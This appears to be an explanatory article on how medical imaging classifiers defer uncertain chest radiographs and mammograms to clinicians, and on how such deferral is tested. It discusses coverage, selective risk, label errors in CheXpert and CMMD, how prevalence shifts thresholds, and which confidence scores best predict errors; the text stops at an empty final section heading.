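# Deferring uncertain chest radiographs and mammograms to clinicians: how selective prediction is tested and what the tests show about safety

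## What does it mean for an imaging model to defer a case?

Selective prediction lets a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, answer only when its confidence in the answer passes a threshold. In medical imaging, cases below the threshold go to a clinician, usually a radiologist. This is called deferral, and researchers also call it referral, rejection or abstention. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that more than 99% of breast screening examinations show no cancer and that radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images. A model that handled some of those images would save part of that time, but the hard question is whether it can do so safely, since nobody has to check the images it keeps.

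The idea of deferral began with machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) showed how such a machine could make the fewest errors for a given rate of rejected characters, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave a general rule for when to reject. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) introduced the name "selective classification". *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the method to deep networks, which are now used to read medical images.

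### Two reading tasks

A chest radiograph is an X-ray image of the heart, lungs and ribs, and the reader has to name whatever is abnormal in it. There may be several findings. For example, a failing heart can be enlarged and cause fluid in the lungs (edema) and around them (pleural effusion). CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients, therefore has a separate label for each of 14 observations (*Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images*, 2025). Some findings are harder to settle from the image alone. *CheXpercept* (2026), a test for models that combine vision and language, treats opacity and consolidation as directly visible. For pneumonia, edema and three other conditions, the model only has to judge whether the image shows signs that suggest them, because a doctor would also want the symptoms and other patient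 data. Training on more images therefore cannot remove all uncertainty about pneumonia.

Deferral is more complicated when a model gives many answers per image. A model might answer on effusion but defer on pneumonia, so a radiologist would still have to open the image. Suppose a model deferred each of 14 findings on 10% of radiographs, independently of the others. It would answer 90% of the questions, but only 23% of radiographs (0.9 to the 14th power) would need no radiologist. Real findings cluster in the same patients, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice. Still, a figure for the share of chest radiographs a model can handle means little without knowing whether it is a share of findings or of images.

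Mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, are read for a narrower purpose, which is to find cancer. In screening, they are taken of women without symptoms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 sites of the German program, where each woman has four images taken and two radiologists read them independently. If either radiologist finds the images suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Of 461,818 women, the sites recalled 41.9 per 1,000 and found breast cancer in 6.2 per 1,000. Most organized European programs use this kind of double reading, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

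Diagnostic mammography starts from a suspicion, such as a lump or an abnormal screening image. The reader judges whether a lesion is benign or malignant, and pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, can determine which it is. Cancer is far more common among women having diagnostic mammograms than among those being screened, so a model with good results on diagnostic images was tested on a different mix of cases from the one in a screening clinic.

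### From an image to a decision

A deep network turns the pixels of an image into a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, which users read as a probability. A cut-off turns the probability into a label. With a cut-off of 0.5, a pneumonia probability of 0.95 becomes "present" and one of 0.05 becomes "absent". A separate confidence score ranks cases for deferral. In its simplest form, it is the probability of the model's answer, so both of these radiographs score 0.95, while a radiograph with a pneumonia probability of 0.55 scores 0.55. A deferral threshold of 0.8 would retain the first two and pass the last to a radiologist. The cut-off and the deferral threshold can be changed independently.

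Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the confidence score only has to put cases in the right order; it need not be an accurate probability. Squaring every score, for instance, would leave the same 300 images with the lowest confidence. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is a separate property, and a model may rank cases well even if its stated probabilities are all too high.

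Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to defer. An image may be ambiguous because it lies where diseased and healthy cases overlap or where the model has learned the wrong boundary between them. Or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. A network trained only to tell classes apart does not model what its training images looked like, so its class probabilities can help identify ambiguous images but cannot be relied on to identify novel ones. For example, it can assign a class a probability of 0.99 even when the image comes from an unfamiliar machine.

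### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model checks 1,000 chest radiographs for a single finding. When it answers every case (full coverage), it makes 100 errors, a rate of 10%. If it instead defers the 300 radiographs with the lowest confidence scores, and those include 72 of the errors, 28 errors remain among the 700 retained cases. Coverage, the share of cases the model answers itself, is then 70%, and the deferral rate is 30%. Selective risk, the error rate among the retained cases, is 28 in 700, or 4%.

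All of the improvement comes from the ranking, since the model is no better at reading radiographs than before. Deferring 300 images at random would remove about 30 errors and leave about 70 in the other 700, so the error rate would still be 10%. In the example, the model is wrong on 24% of the deferred images, six times its error rate on the retained ones.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call errors like the remaining 28 silent failures, meaning wrong answers given with enough confidence to avoid deferral. Their generalized risk divides these errors by all 1,000 cases, which gives 2.8%. A patient whose radiograph the model has retained has a 4% chance of a wrong answer from it, while 2.8% is the chance before anyone knows whether the model will answer. Neither figure includes the radiologist's mistakes.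 If the radiologist misread 30 of the 300 deferred images, 58 of the 1,000 patients would receive wrong readings.

The definitions carry over to any measure of error. Let f(x) be the model's answer for image x, y the truth, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. Let g(x) be 1 for a retained image and 0 for a deferred one, and let E stand for the average over all cases. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage

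A working point is a fixed threshold together with the coverage and error rate it gives. Moving the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve. For example, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) ranked 1,000 images at a time by uncertainty and computed the error rate for every retained set, from the single most certain image up to all 1,000. Methods can then be compared by the area under such curves, called AURC for selective risk and AUGRC for generalized risk.

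*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. A hospital short of readers might fix coverage at 70% and minimize selective risk at that level. A more cautious hospital might cap selective risk at 2% and accept the resulting coverage. Chow's approach instead compares how bad a wrong answer is with how bad a deferral is. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the best rule is to defer every case whose chance of error exceeds one in ten. That rule requires reliable probabilities and a judgment of how much worse a missed cancer is than a deferral, which may be why much of the later work specifies risk or coverage directly.

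Coverage also depends on which images are used to set the threshold. For 70% coverage, developers usually take the 30th percentile of the confidence scores on a separate set of calibration images, so coverage on new patients can differ from the target. Mozannar and Sontag took the percentile from the test images themselves in a CheXpert experiment for *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), which gives exactly the target coverage. A clinic can't do this because its patients arrive one at a time.

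"Coverage" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers. There, it means the chance that the set contains the true answer. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) uses this method. A conformal model that listed every density category for every woman would have 100% coverage but give the radiologist no useful information.

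### Which errors count

The usual form of selective risk weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, while clinical measures count them separately. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the reader clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that do not.

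A small set of lesions in *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) shows how far these can diverge from accuracy. Radiologists had rated 62 breast masses as "probably benign", and pathology found 58 benign and four malignant. If the rating counts as a verdict of benign, the radiologists were right 93.55% of the time, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. The model was right on only 79.03% of the masses but caught three of the four cancers. Its figures imply 12 false alarms and a positive predictive value of 20%. A selective risk computed on the same masses would favor the radiologists, even though they missed all four cancers. The comparison is harsh on the radiologists, since the set includes only masses they thought probably benign, and four cancers are too few to rank anyone.

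Predictive values also depend on prevalence, the share of cases in which the disease is present. In the German program, about six in seven recalled women did not have cancer. A model that called every mammogram in that program normal would have a negative predictive value of about 99.4%, counting only the cancers that screening found. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reported a negative predictive value of 94.6% and a sensitivity of 93% for a new system that adds information about reliability to AI readings of mammograms. If that system does better than chance, a value of 94.6% means that its test cases contained far more cancer than a screening population does.

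Sensitivity and specificity both shift with the cut-off, so researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one against the other. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher disease probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Failure AUROC applies the same calculation to the confidence score, giving the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Selective AUROC is the disease-detection AUROC calculated on the retained cases only.

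### Who reads the image

The methods described so far defer cases based on the model's confidence alone. In learning to defer, which *DeferredSeg* (2026) calls "expert-aware triage", developers train the deferral rule on the errors of both the model and the clinician. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on a certain kind of faint rib fracture and radiologists are right 70% of the time. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would send those images to the radiologists even though they are less accurate, while a rule trained on both sets of errors would leave them with the model. Such a rule can also defer images on which the model is confident if radiologists are more accurate on them.

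Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, add another choice. Their system can answer alone, pass the radiograph to a clinician, or pass it on with the model's suggestion. They used 324 chest radiographs that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Average accuracy was nearly identical for the model (92.0%), the radiologists (91.9%) and the radiologists with AI help (92.3%), but which of the three was most accurate varied by finding. Unlike a confidence threshold, a learned rule can take these differences into account.

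Clinical workflows with similar names often do not replace the radiologist. The closest match to selective prediction is decision referral, in which the model decides the examinations it confidently rates as normal or highly suspicious and radiologists read the uncertain ones. A rule-out device removes only the low-risk examinations. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes a rule-out simulation that classified every examination with a low AI score as negative, using a cut-off chosen in advance to exclude about half of the examinations.

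The German study used software built for decision referral, but radiologists still read the 56.7% of examinations that the software tagged as normal. In MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial summarized by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, the AI score decided whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram. The system that Hall covered also leaves the reading to a person and supplies the uncertainty as advice. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, hold that commercial AI tools should at most assist radiologists, who may always overrule them. Good results from such workflows are evidence about people reading with AI, and they apply only partly to a model whose answer is final.

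Under that stricter arrangement, no radiologist sees the cases a model keeps, so the safety claim is that the model gets those cases right. Supporting this claim requires a low selective risk at the chosen working point and little missed disease among the silent failures, both shown in patients whose data were not used to set the threshold. In the example of 1,000 radiographs, the model keeps the 700 that pass the threshold and gets 672 right and 28 wrong.

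## What do CheXpert, CMMD and similar datasets allow a test to measure?

To measure a model's error rate on the cases it answers rather than defers, a test needs the correct answer, or label, for each case. For most public chest radiographs, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, while for some mammograms they come from biopsies. The source of the labels limits how low an error rate the test can confirm, and the choice of patients limits where the result applies.

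### How CheXpert got its labels

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built the CheXpert dataset from Stanford Hospital radiographs dating from October 2002 to July 2017. They wrote a program to label the radiographs for 14 observations: 12 kinds of abnormality, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding". The program searches the summary of each radiology report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. A single positive mention makes the finding positive for the whole study, which may include a frontal and a side view. If there are no positive mentions, a single uncertain mention makes the finding uncertain. Many reports do not mention a given finding, and the published counts include those studies among the negatives.

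To check the program, two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports by hand. The program's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and spurious detections, was 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for recognizing negations and 0.77 for recognizing uncertainty. These scores only measure how well the program handles reports, which can themselves be wrong about the images.

Two small sets have better labels. Three radiologists labeled the validation set, which has images from 200 patients, by majority vote. Eight radiologists read the test set, which has studies from 500 patients. Five of them set the labels by majority vote, and the other three were compared with the model.

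Those three readers let researchers estimate how a radiologist would do on particular cases, which a dataset with one label per image does not allow. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compares how well the readers and eight models from a public competition detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. All eight models reported it in 148 of the 500 patients. One reader correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients in that group who did not have it, but missed 16% of those who did. The readers had no patient history or earlier images, which Irvin and colleagues note lowers radiologists' accuracy, so the test set probably understates how accurate a clinician would be on a deferred case.

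### What the "uncertain" label records

CheXpert's "uncertain" label covers both hedged statements in a report, such as "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema", and uninformative ones, such as "heart size is stable", which could describe a normal or an enlarged heart. A model's confidence in its prediction need not match the wording of the report, so the share of "uncertain" images that it defers is a poor measure of how well it defers.

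Anyone who tests deferral on these labels must decide how to handle the uncertain studies, which are common for some findings. In the training set of 187,641 studies, pneumonia is labeled positive in 4,576 and uncertain in 15,658. The handling of uncertain studies alone can change a model's measured error rate. A model that always answers "no pneumonia" has an error rate of 2.4% if uncertain studies count as negative, 2.7% if they are dropped, and 10.8% if they count as positive.

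*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes dropping studies with uncertain labels as standard practice. This is awkward for a deferral test because it removes many of the ambiguous images that deferral is meant to catch. It also changes the meaning of coverage. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), dropping removes 12.8% of studies. A model that answers 80% of the remainder appears to have 80% coverage, but in a clinic it would also receive the uncertain studies. If it deferred them all, its coverage would be 70%. If it answered them all, its coverage would be 83%, with an unknown number of extra errors.

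A model that confidently answers "absent" scores better when uncertain labels count as negative than when they count as positive. The better choice depends on the finding. Irvin and colleagues trained models under each rule and tested them on images that radiologists had labelled. For atelectasis, the AUROC was 0.858 when uncertain labels counted as positive in training and 0.811 when they counted as negative. For consolidation, counting them as negative gave the higher AUROC (0.932 against 0.899), though that difference was not statistically significant. Their explanation is that reports often offer atelectasis and consolidation as alternatives, and radiologists who look at the image often settle on atelectasis. For an enlarged heart, treating "uncertain" as a third class worked best, perhaps because many of those cases are borderline. A single rule for all 14 observations will therefore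 be wrong for some of them.

### What label errors do to a deferral test

CheXpert's labels can be wrong when its labelling program misreads a radiology report. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report on a patient with lymphoma that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the radiograph as showing pneumonia.

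The report may also differ from what other radiologists see in the image. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), two groups of radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest studies. In 194 of them, the report was abnormal but the radiologists reviewing the image found nothing. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) found significant disagreement of the same kind on CheXpert's test set.

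Fytas and colleagues compared image labels with report labels for 650 studies from Cambridge. Radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the images. Of the 794 findings they marked as present on the images, 59% were labelled negative in the reports. Of the 618 findings marked as present in the reports, 40% were labelled negative on the images.

Some disagreements between report labels and image labels aren't errors, because the radiologist who wrote the report knew the patient's history, which can turn a vague opacity into a specific diagnosis. The Cambridge radiologists also often disagreed about labels from images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two of them scored 0.15 for atelectasis on the images, compared with at least 0.80 for each of the four main findings in the reports. Report labels are more consistent, but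 that only shows agreement about what the text says.

The effect on selective risk is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no finding. Let r be the true selective risk and e the share of wrong labels among the retained cases, and suppose the label errors have nothing to do with the model's errors. Then

measured selective risk = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

In the earlier example, r was 4%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about 34 of the 672 correct answers count as errors, and one or two of the 28 real errors count as correct. The measured risk is then 8.6%, more than double the true risk. Even a perfect model would have a measured risk of 5%, so a hospital that wanted to cap selective risk at 2% could not use these labels to confirm that any model met the cap. Deferring more cases would not help unless the wrong labels happened to be on the deferred images.

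*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated diagnostic systems with true sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 98% and found that faulty labels usually made them look worse than they were. The size of the error depended on disease prevalence.

Label errors can also make the measured risk too low, which is more dangerous. A network trained on a program's labels can learn the program's mistakes, as Rafferty and Rajan warn. Suppose 35 of the 700 retained cases have wrong labels and the model reproduces all 35, while agreeing with the labels everywhere else. The measured selective risk is then zero, although the true risk is 5%. All 35 are silent failures, and no score calculated from the same labels can reveal them. Testing on images that radiologists have labelled independently can, so CheXpert's 500 test patients, whose images were labelled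 this way, are more valuable than their number suggests.

The source of the labels can also change which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked models by AUROC at full coverage, once with image labels and once with report labels. The two rankings were nearly the same for pleural effusion (a correlation of about 0.96), but almost unrelated for atelectasis among the vision-language models the team had fine-tuned (about 0.21).

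### What CMMD contains

The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) has more reliable labels. *An Online Mammography Database with Biopsy Confirmed Types* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,775 patients who had mammograms at two hospitals in southern China between July 2012 and January 2016. Every patient had a needle biopsy, and the labels are based on the tissue results, so a model that repeats a radiologist's mistake is scored as wrong.

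One part of CMMD covers 1,026 patients, with 544 benign and 563 malignant labels. The other covers 749 patients, all with cancer. There are exactly two images for each label, so the labels evidently apply to breasts rather than patients. The two parts together contain 1,856 labelled breasts and 3,712 images, and 71% of the breasts are labelled malignant. CMMD has no "normal" category. A test on it measures how well a model separates cancer from benign disease in patients whose doctors already thought a biopsy was worthwhile.

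The public release of CMMD on The Cancer Imaging Archive is larger than described above, with 5,202 images from the same 1,775 patients. The extra 1,490 images show 745 breasts with no label. According to the archive, patients in the all-cancer part have clinical data for only one breast, and the other is benign. Counting these unlabeled breasts as benign lowers the malignant share from 71% to 50%, so two teams can report results on CMMD after testing quite different mixes of cases.

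An experienced radiologist looked at one view of each of the 2,601 breasts for *Breast cancer classification based on breast tissue structures*. After some exclusions, the study had 1,167 images with cancer, 215 with benign lesions and 1,054 with normal tissue. Only 745 breasts lacked a label, so at least 309 of the normal-looking ones must have had one, presumably "benign". More importantly for safety, the exclusions include 140 images from cancer patients in which the radiologist could not identify the lesion, about 11% of the cancers. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of how tissue looks, but in a deferral test it would remove cancers that a model might well confidently classify as cancer-free.

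### How other public datasets compare

MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 chest radiographs from a Boston hospital. Its labels come from the same program as CheXpert's, so the two datasets share the "uncertain" label and the program's mistakes. Training on one and testing on the other therefore does not independently check the labels. Rafferty and Rajan add that MIMIC-CXR overrepresents critically ill patients, so its mix of findings differs from that of a general hospital.

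Radiologists assigned the labels in RSNA Pneumonia (about 26,000 images, one finding) and VinDr-CXR (about 18,000 images, many findings) by reading the images. According to Sun and colleagues, VinDr-CXR and CheXpert both include individual readers' opinions, but none formed with AI help. Their main experiment used 324 radiographs from the Collab-CXR dataset, which have both opinions formed with AI help and opinions formed without it, from up to ten radiologists per image. A different combination of radiologists read each image, so the team had to pool them into one imaginary reader.

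The mammography datasets differ even more in the source of their labels. CBIS-DDSM is a selection from 2,620 scanned film studies with verified pathology, according to The Cancer Imaging Archive, so its cancer rate depends on how its curators chose cases. VinDr-Mammo, from Vietnam, uses radiologists' ratings of suspicion as labels, so a model scores well by agreeing with the radiologists. EMBED, from Emory University in Atlanta, includes both screening and diagnostic examinations and links radiologists' ratings from routine care to pathology results.

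Collections drawn from screening differ greatly from CMMD. *Applying Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Detection in Radiology* describes the British OPTIMAM database as covering 173,319 women, of whom 154,832 had normal breasts. The database also includes 1,888 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen judged normal. These matter because some are cancers that human readers missed. However, 6.7% of the women in OPTIMAM had cancer, about ten times the rate found in the German screening program. The Swedish CSAW cohort is closer to ordinary practice. PhysioNet, a repository of medical data, describes it as covering all women aged 40 to 74 who took part in Stockholm's screening program between 2008 and 2015.

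### Why a threshold from CMMD fails in screening

The effect of prevalence on predictive values can be calculated. If p is the prevalence, then

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The table applies this to a hypothetical model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, for 10,000 women at three levels of prevalence.

| Share with cancer | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Positive answers that are right | Negative answers that are right |
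|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (close to CMMD) | 6,300 | 700 | 300 | 95% | 79% |
| 6.7% (as in OPTIMAM) | 603 | 67 | 933 | 39% | 99.2% |
| 0.6% (as in the German program) | 54 | 6 | 994 | 5% | 99.9% |

When cancer is much rarer among the patients tested, the same model's positive answers go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. A larger share of its negative answers is correct, but only because there are fewer cancers to miss, and the model still misses one in ten of them.

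Confidence scores shift in the same way. Suppose a model with accurate probabilities on CMMD gives an image a 0.9 probability of cancer, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds before seeing the image were 70 to 30, so the image raised them by a factor of about 3.9. In screening, the starting odds are 6 to 994, and the same factor raises the probability to 2.3%. If the model still gave such images a score of 0.9 and deferred only those below 0.8, it would classify them as cancer and be wrong about 98 times in 100.

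Coverage also changes with prevalence, even when the threshold and the model stay the same. Suppose a threshold retains 80% of malignant cases and 40% of the others. Coverage is then 68% at 70% prevalence and about 40% at 0.6% prevalence. A hospital that planned its staffing for 68% coverage would have nearly twice as many deferred cases as it expected.

Developers can adjust probabilities for a known change in prevalence, using the same arithmetic as above. This works only if cancers in screening look like those in CMMD and healthy breasts look like its benign ones. The second condition fails because women with benign findings in CMMD usually needed a biopsy, while most women in screening have nothing suspicious. The model's specificity in screening could be higher or lower than on CMMD, and developers cannot tell which from CMMD. Its sensitivity could also change if cancers in screening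 are smaller.

Chest radiographs offer direct evidence that the mix of patients affects accuracy itself. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used notes from earlier hospital stays in MIMIC-CXR to estimate how likely each finding was before the radiograph was taken. The models tended to separate diseased from healthy patients less well when that likelihood was high. Developers therefore have to set a screening threshold on screening images that include enough cancers to measure how many the model misses.

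### Findings, images and patients

A result also depends on what counts as one case. Sun's system defers one finding on one image at a time. CheXpert's labels apply to a study, and the models of Irvin and colleagues give each study the highest probability from any of its views. If the probability of pneumonia is 0.3 on the frontal view and 0.9 on the side view, the study gets 0.9. A model that defers predictions with a confidence below 0.8 would retain this study. If it scored the views separately, it would defer the frontal view, where it is only 0.7 confident that pneumonia is absent, and retain the side view. Coverage for this patient is 100% by study and 50% by image.

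If a model clears all four mammograms of a woman with cancer in one breast, it is right on two images and wrong on two, but it has missed her cancer. If it flags the cancer in one view and clears the other, it is wrong on one image, but a clinic that acts on any flagged view would still recall her. Workload also depends on the whole examination, because the radiologist is spared reading it only if the model defers none of its images. Counting both errors and coverage by patient is therefore the safest default, unless the clinic divides the reading task by finding or by breast.

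Researchers also need to keep each patient's images together when they divide a dataset. A deferral test needs separate images for training the model, for tuning it and choosing the threshold, and for the final measurement. Two radiographs of the same person share a rib cage, perhaps a pacemaker, and often a diagnosis. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network can recognize the patient and give an answer with unwarranted confidence. If one is in the tuning set and the other in the test set, the threshold has in effect been fitted to the test patients, so the measured coverage and error rate will be closer to their targets than they would be for new patients. CheXpert has more than three images per patient on average, so a random split by image would put many patients in more than one set. Wang and colleagues avoided this by assigning all of a patient's images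 and notes to a single set.

Splitting CMMD by patient number would miss a few duplicate images. The Cancer Imaging Archive warns that four images filed under patient D1-0202 appear to be identical to four under D2-0284, and that another pair of patients shares one image. Five duplicates among 5,202 images will hardly change a result, but researchers should still compare the image files to catch them.

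## How do models choose which images to defer, and how much does accuracy gain?

Many studies report that a new system makes fewer errors than older ones after deferral. Its scores may be better at ranking the images by how likely the classifier is to get them wrong, or its classifier may have made fewer errors before deferral. Only better ranking shows that the system is better at choosing which images to defer. A fair comparison therefore uses the same classifier for every system, or at least a measure that doesn't improve just because a classifier is more accurate before deferral.

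### Scores from a single probability

For a yes-or-no finding with probability p and a cut-off of 0.5, the probability of the predicted class is the larger of p and 1 − p. Another common confidence score is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy peaks when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the model defers the images with the highest entropy.

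For a yes-or-no finding, predicted-class probability and entropy always defer the same images, because both depend only on how far the finding's predicted probability, p, is from 0.5. As p moves away from 0.5 in either direction, the class probability rises and the entropy falls. For example, p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 both give a class probability of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.33 (using natural logarithms), while p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 both give 0.6 and 0.67. A study that reports a gain from entropy on a yes-or-no finding would therefore have found the same gain with class probability.

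Class probability and entropy can rank images differently if the cut-off is not 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.2, images with p = 0.3 and p = 0.5 both count as "present", and their predicted-class probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5. The first image would be deferred before the second under class probability, but after it under entropy. The rankings can also differ when there are more than two classes. For three diseases, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 indicate more confidence than 0.5, 0.5 and 0 by class probability, but less by entropy, which is 0.95 for the first set and 0.69 for the second.

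### Scores from repeated predictions, distances and second models

Some methods collect several predictions for the same image. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time, so each pass over an image gives a slightly different probability. An ensemble collects predictions from several separately trained networks. Test-time augmentation runs one network on slightly altered copies of the image, such as slightly rotated ones.

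Developers can base the uncertainty score on the average of these predictions or on how much they disagree. Suppose five networks give one radiograph pneumonia probabilities between 0.68 and 0.72, and another radiograph probabilities between 0.4 and 1.0, with an average of 0.7 for both. The two radiographs get the same score if it is based on the average, but a system that measures disagreement, for example with the standard deviation, would defer the second one first. Averaging also usually improves the answers, so an ensemble can have a lower selective risk than a single network even if its uncertainty scores are no better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

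Other scores use the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before its final output. TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest training image outside the predicted class by the distance to the nearest one inside it. If a model predicts pneumonia for a radiograph that lies 3 units from the nearest pneumonia example and 6 from the nearest example without pneumonia, the score is 2. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 0.5, and the radiograph would be a good candidate for deferral.

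A developer can also train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. ConfidNet, for example, uses the classifier's internal representation of an image to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. This approach needs labeled cases that the classifier got wrong, and an accurate classifier makes few such errors.

In theory, the best way to rank images is by how likely the observed evidence is if the model's answer is correct, divided by how likely it is if the answer is wrong. *Know When to Abstain* derives this ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Several existing scores approximate it, which may be one reason why elaborate scores often select much the same images for deferral as simple ones.

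### The plain class probability is hard to beat

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores, including all the types above except test-time augmentation, on the same six datasets. The only radiograph dataset was RSNA Pneumonia, with 26,684 images. The others covered breast ultrasound, retinal photographs, abdominal CT, colon tissue and kidney cells. None of the scores beat the plain class probability consistently across datasets. The team got the same result when they repeated the experiments with two other network designs, using only the scores that needed less computation.

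This result is more convincing than most because of the study's design. Wherever possible, the team used the same classifier for every score, and it trained all the networks with dropout so that no method benefited from better training. It also measured failure AUROC, because a risk–coverage curve improves whenever the classifier does, even if the score ranks errors no better. For example, combining three networks into an ensemble raised the disease-detection AUROC from 0.871 to 0.877 on the chest radiographs and from 0.899 to 0.918 on the retinal photographs, but it did not consistently improve the ranking of errors.

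TrustScore did much worse than the class probability on the chest radiographs, although it did well on several other datasets. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the network's internal representation poorly separated images with pneumonia-like opacities from those without, so the nearest training image was a poor indicator of the correct label.

Failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, well above chance, but on most datasets a threshold that retained 80% of the correct answers also retained a large share of the errors. The class probability is a strong baseline mainly because the alternatives do not outperform it.

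The study also measures the difference between calibration and ranking by simulating two models that give identical answers. Each answer has a chance x of being correct, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model's confidence is x, while the second's is 0.9 + 0.1x, so the second model gives an answer with a 20% chance of being correct a confidence of 0.92. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy, was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both had a failure AUROC of 0.82 because their confidence scores rank the answers in the same order.

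But if a clinic deferred every answer with a confidence below 0.8, the first model would defer about 80% of its cases and the second would defer none. A clinic can avoid this difference by setting each model's threshold at a percentile of its scores, as developers usually do.

Some newer evidence favors repeated predictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison on retinal images, found that test-time augmentation cut the glaucoma error rate at 90% coverage from 14.5% to 10.8%. Some of that gain could come from more accurate predictions, since averaging over altered copies of each image can change the prediction as well as how the images are ranked for deferral.

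Label errors may also explain some of the gains on public radiographs. *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (2019) reported that deferring 25% of images raised the F1 score for granuloma, a small nodule, by more than 20%. It also reported that, among 689 images from another dataset whose labels an expert committee had reviewed, uncertainty tended to be higher on those whose labels the committee had corrected. Without such a review, deferral would remove many mislabeled images, and the measured error rate would fall partly because fewer of the remaining labels were wrong.

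### Predicting errors on CheXpert

*CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested a trained error predictor on ten leading models from the CheXpert competition, using the 700 radiologist-labeled studies in the validation and test sets. The baseline measured confidence as the distance between a model's probability and a cut-off chosen for each finding. It predicted the models' errors with an average AUROC of 0.751 over five findings. The trained predictor, which received the same probability along with the patient's age, sex and information about the views, reached 0.881.

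The patient and view data explain little of this gain, since they gave a failure AUROC of only 0.595 on their own. The baseline was probably too weak. Suppose the cut-off for consolidation is 0.2, and two images have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35. Both are 0.15 from the cut-off, so the baseline gives them the same score. If the probabilities are accurate, though, "absent" has a 5% chance of being wrong for the first image, and "present" has a 65% chance of being wrong for the second. A trained predictor can learn this difference, but the ordinary predicted-class probability already reflects it (0.95 against 0.35), and Chen and colleagues did not include that score in their comparison.

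The results also varied by finding, from 0.794 for atelectasis to 0.961 for consolidation. These figures may somewhat overstate performance on new patients, because the competition models were exposed to the 200 validation studies during training.

Chen and colleagues then tried reversing the answers that the predictor rated most likely to be wrong. This raised the F1 score by 0.008 for consolidation and by 0.002 on average. If nearly all of those answers had been wrong, reversing them should have helped much more. A predictor can therefore have a high failure AUROC even when most of the answers it defers are correct, and a clinician would still have to read those images.

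### Unstable images with high confidence

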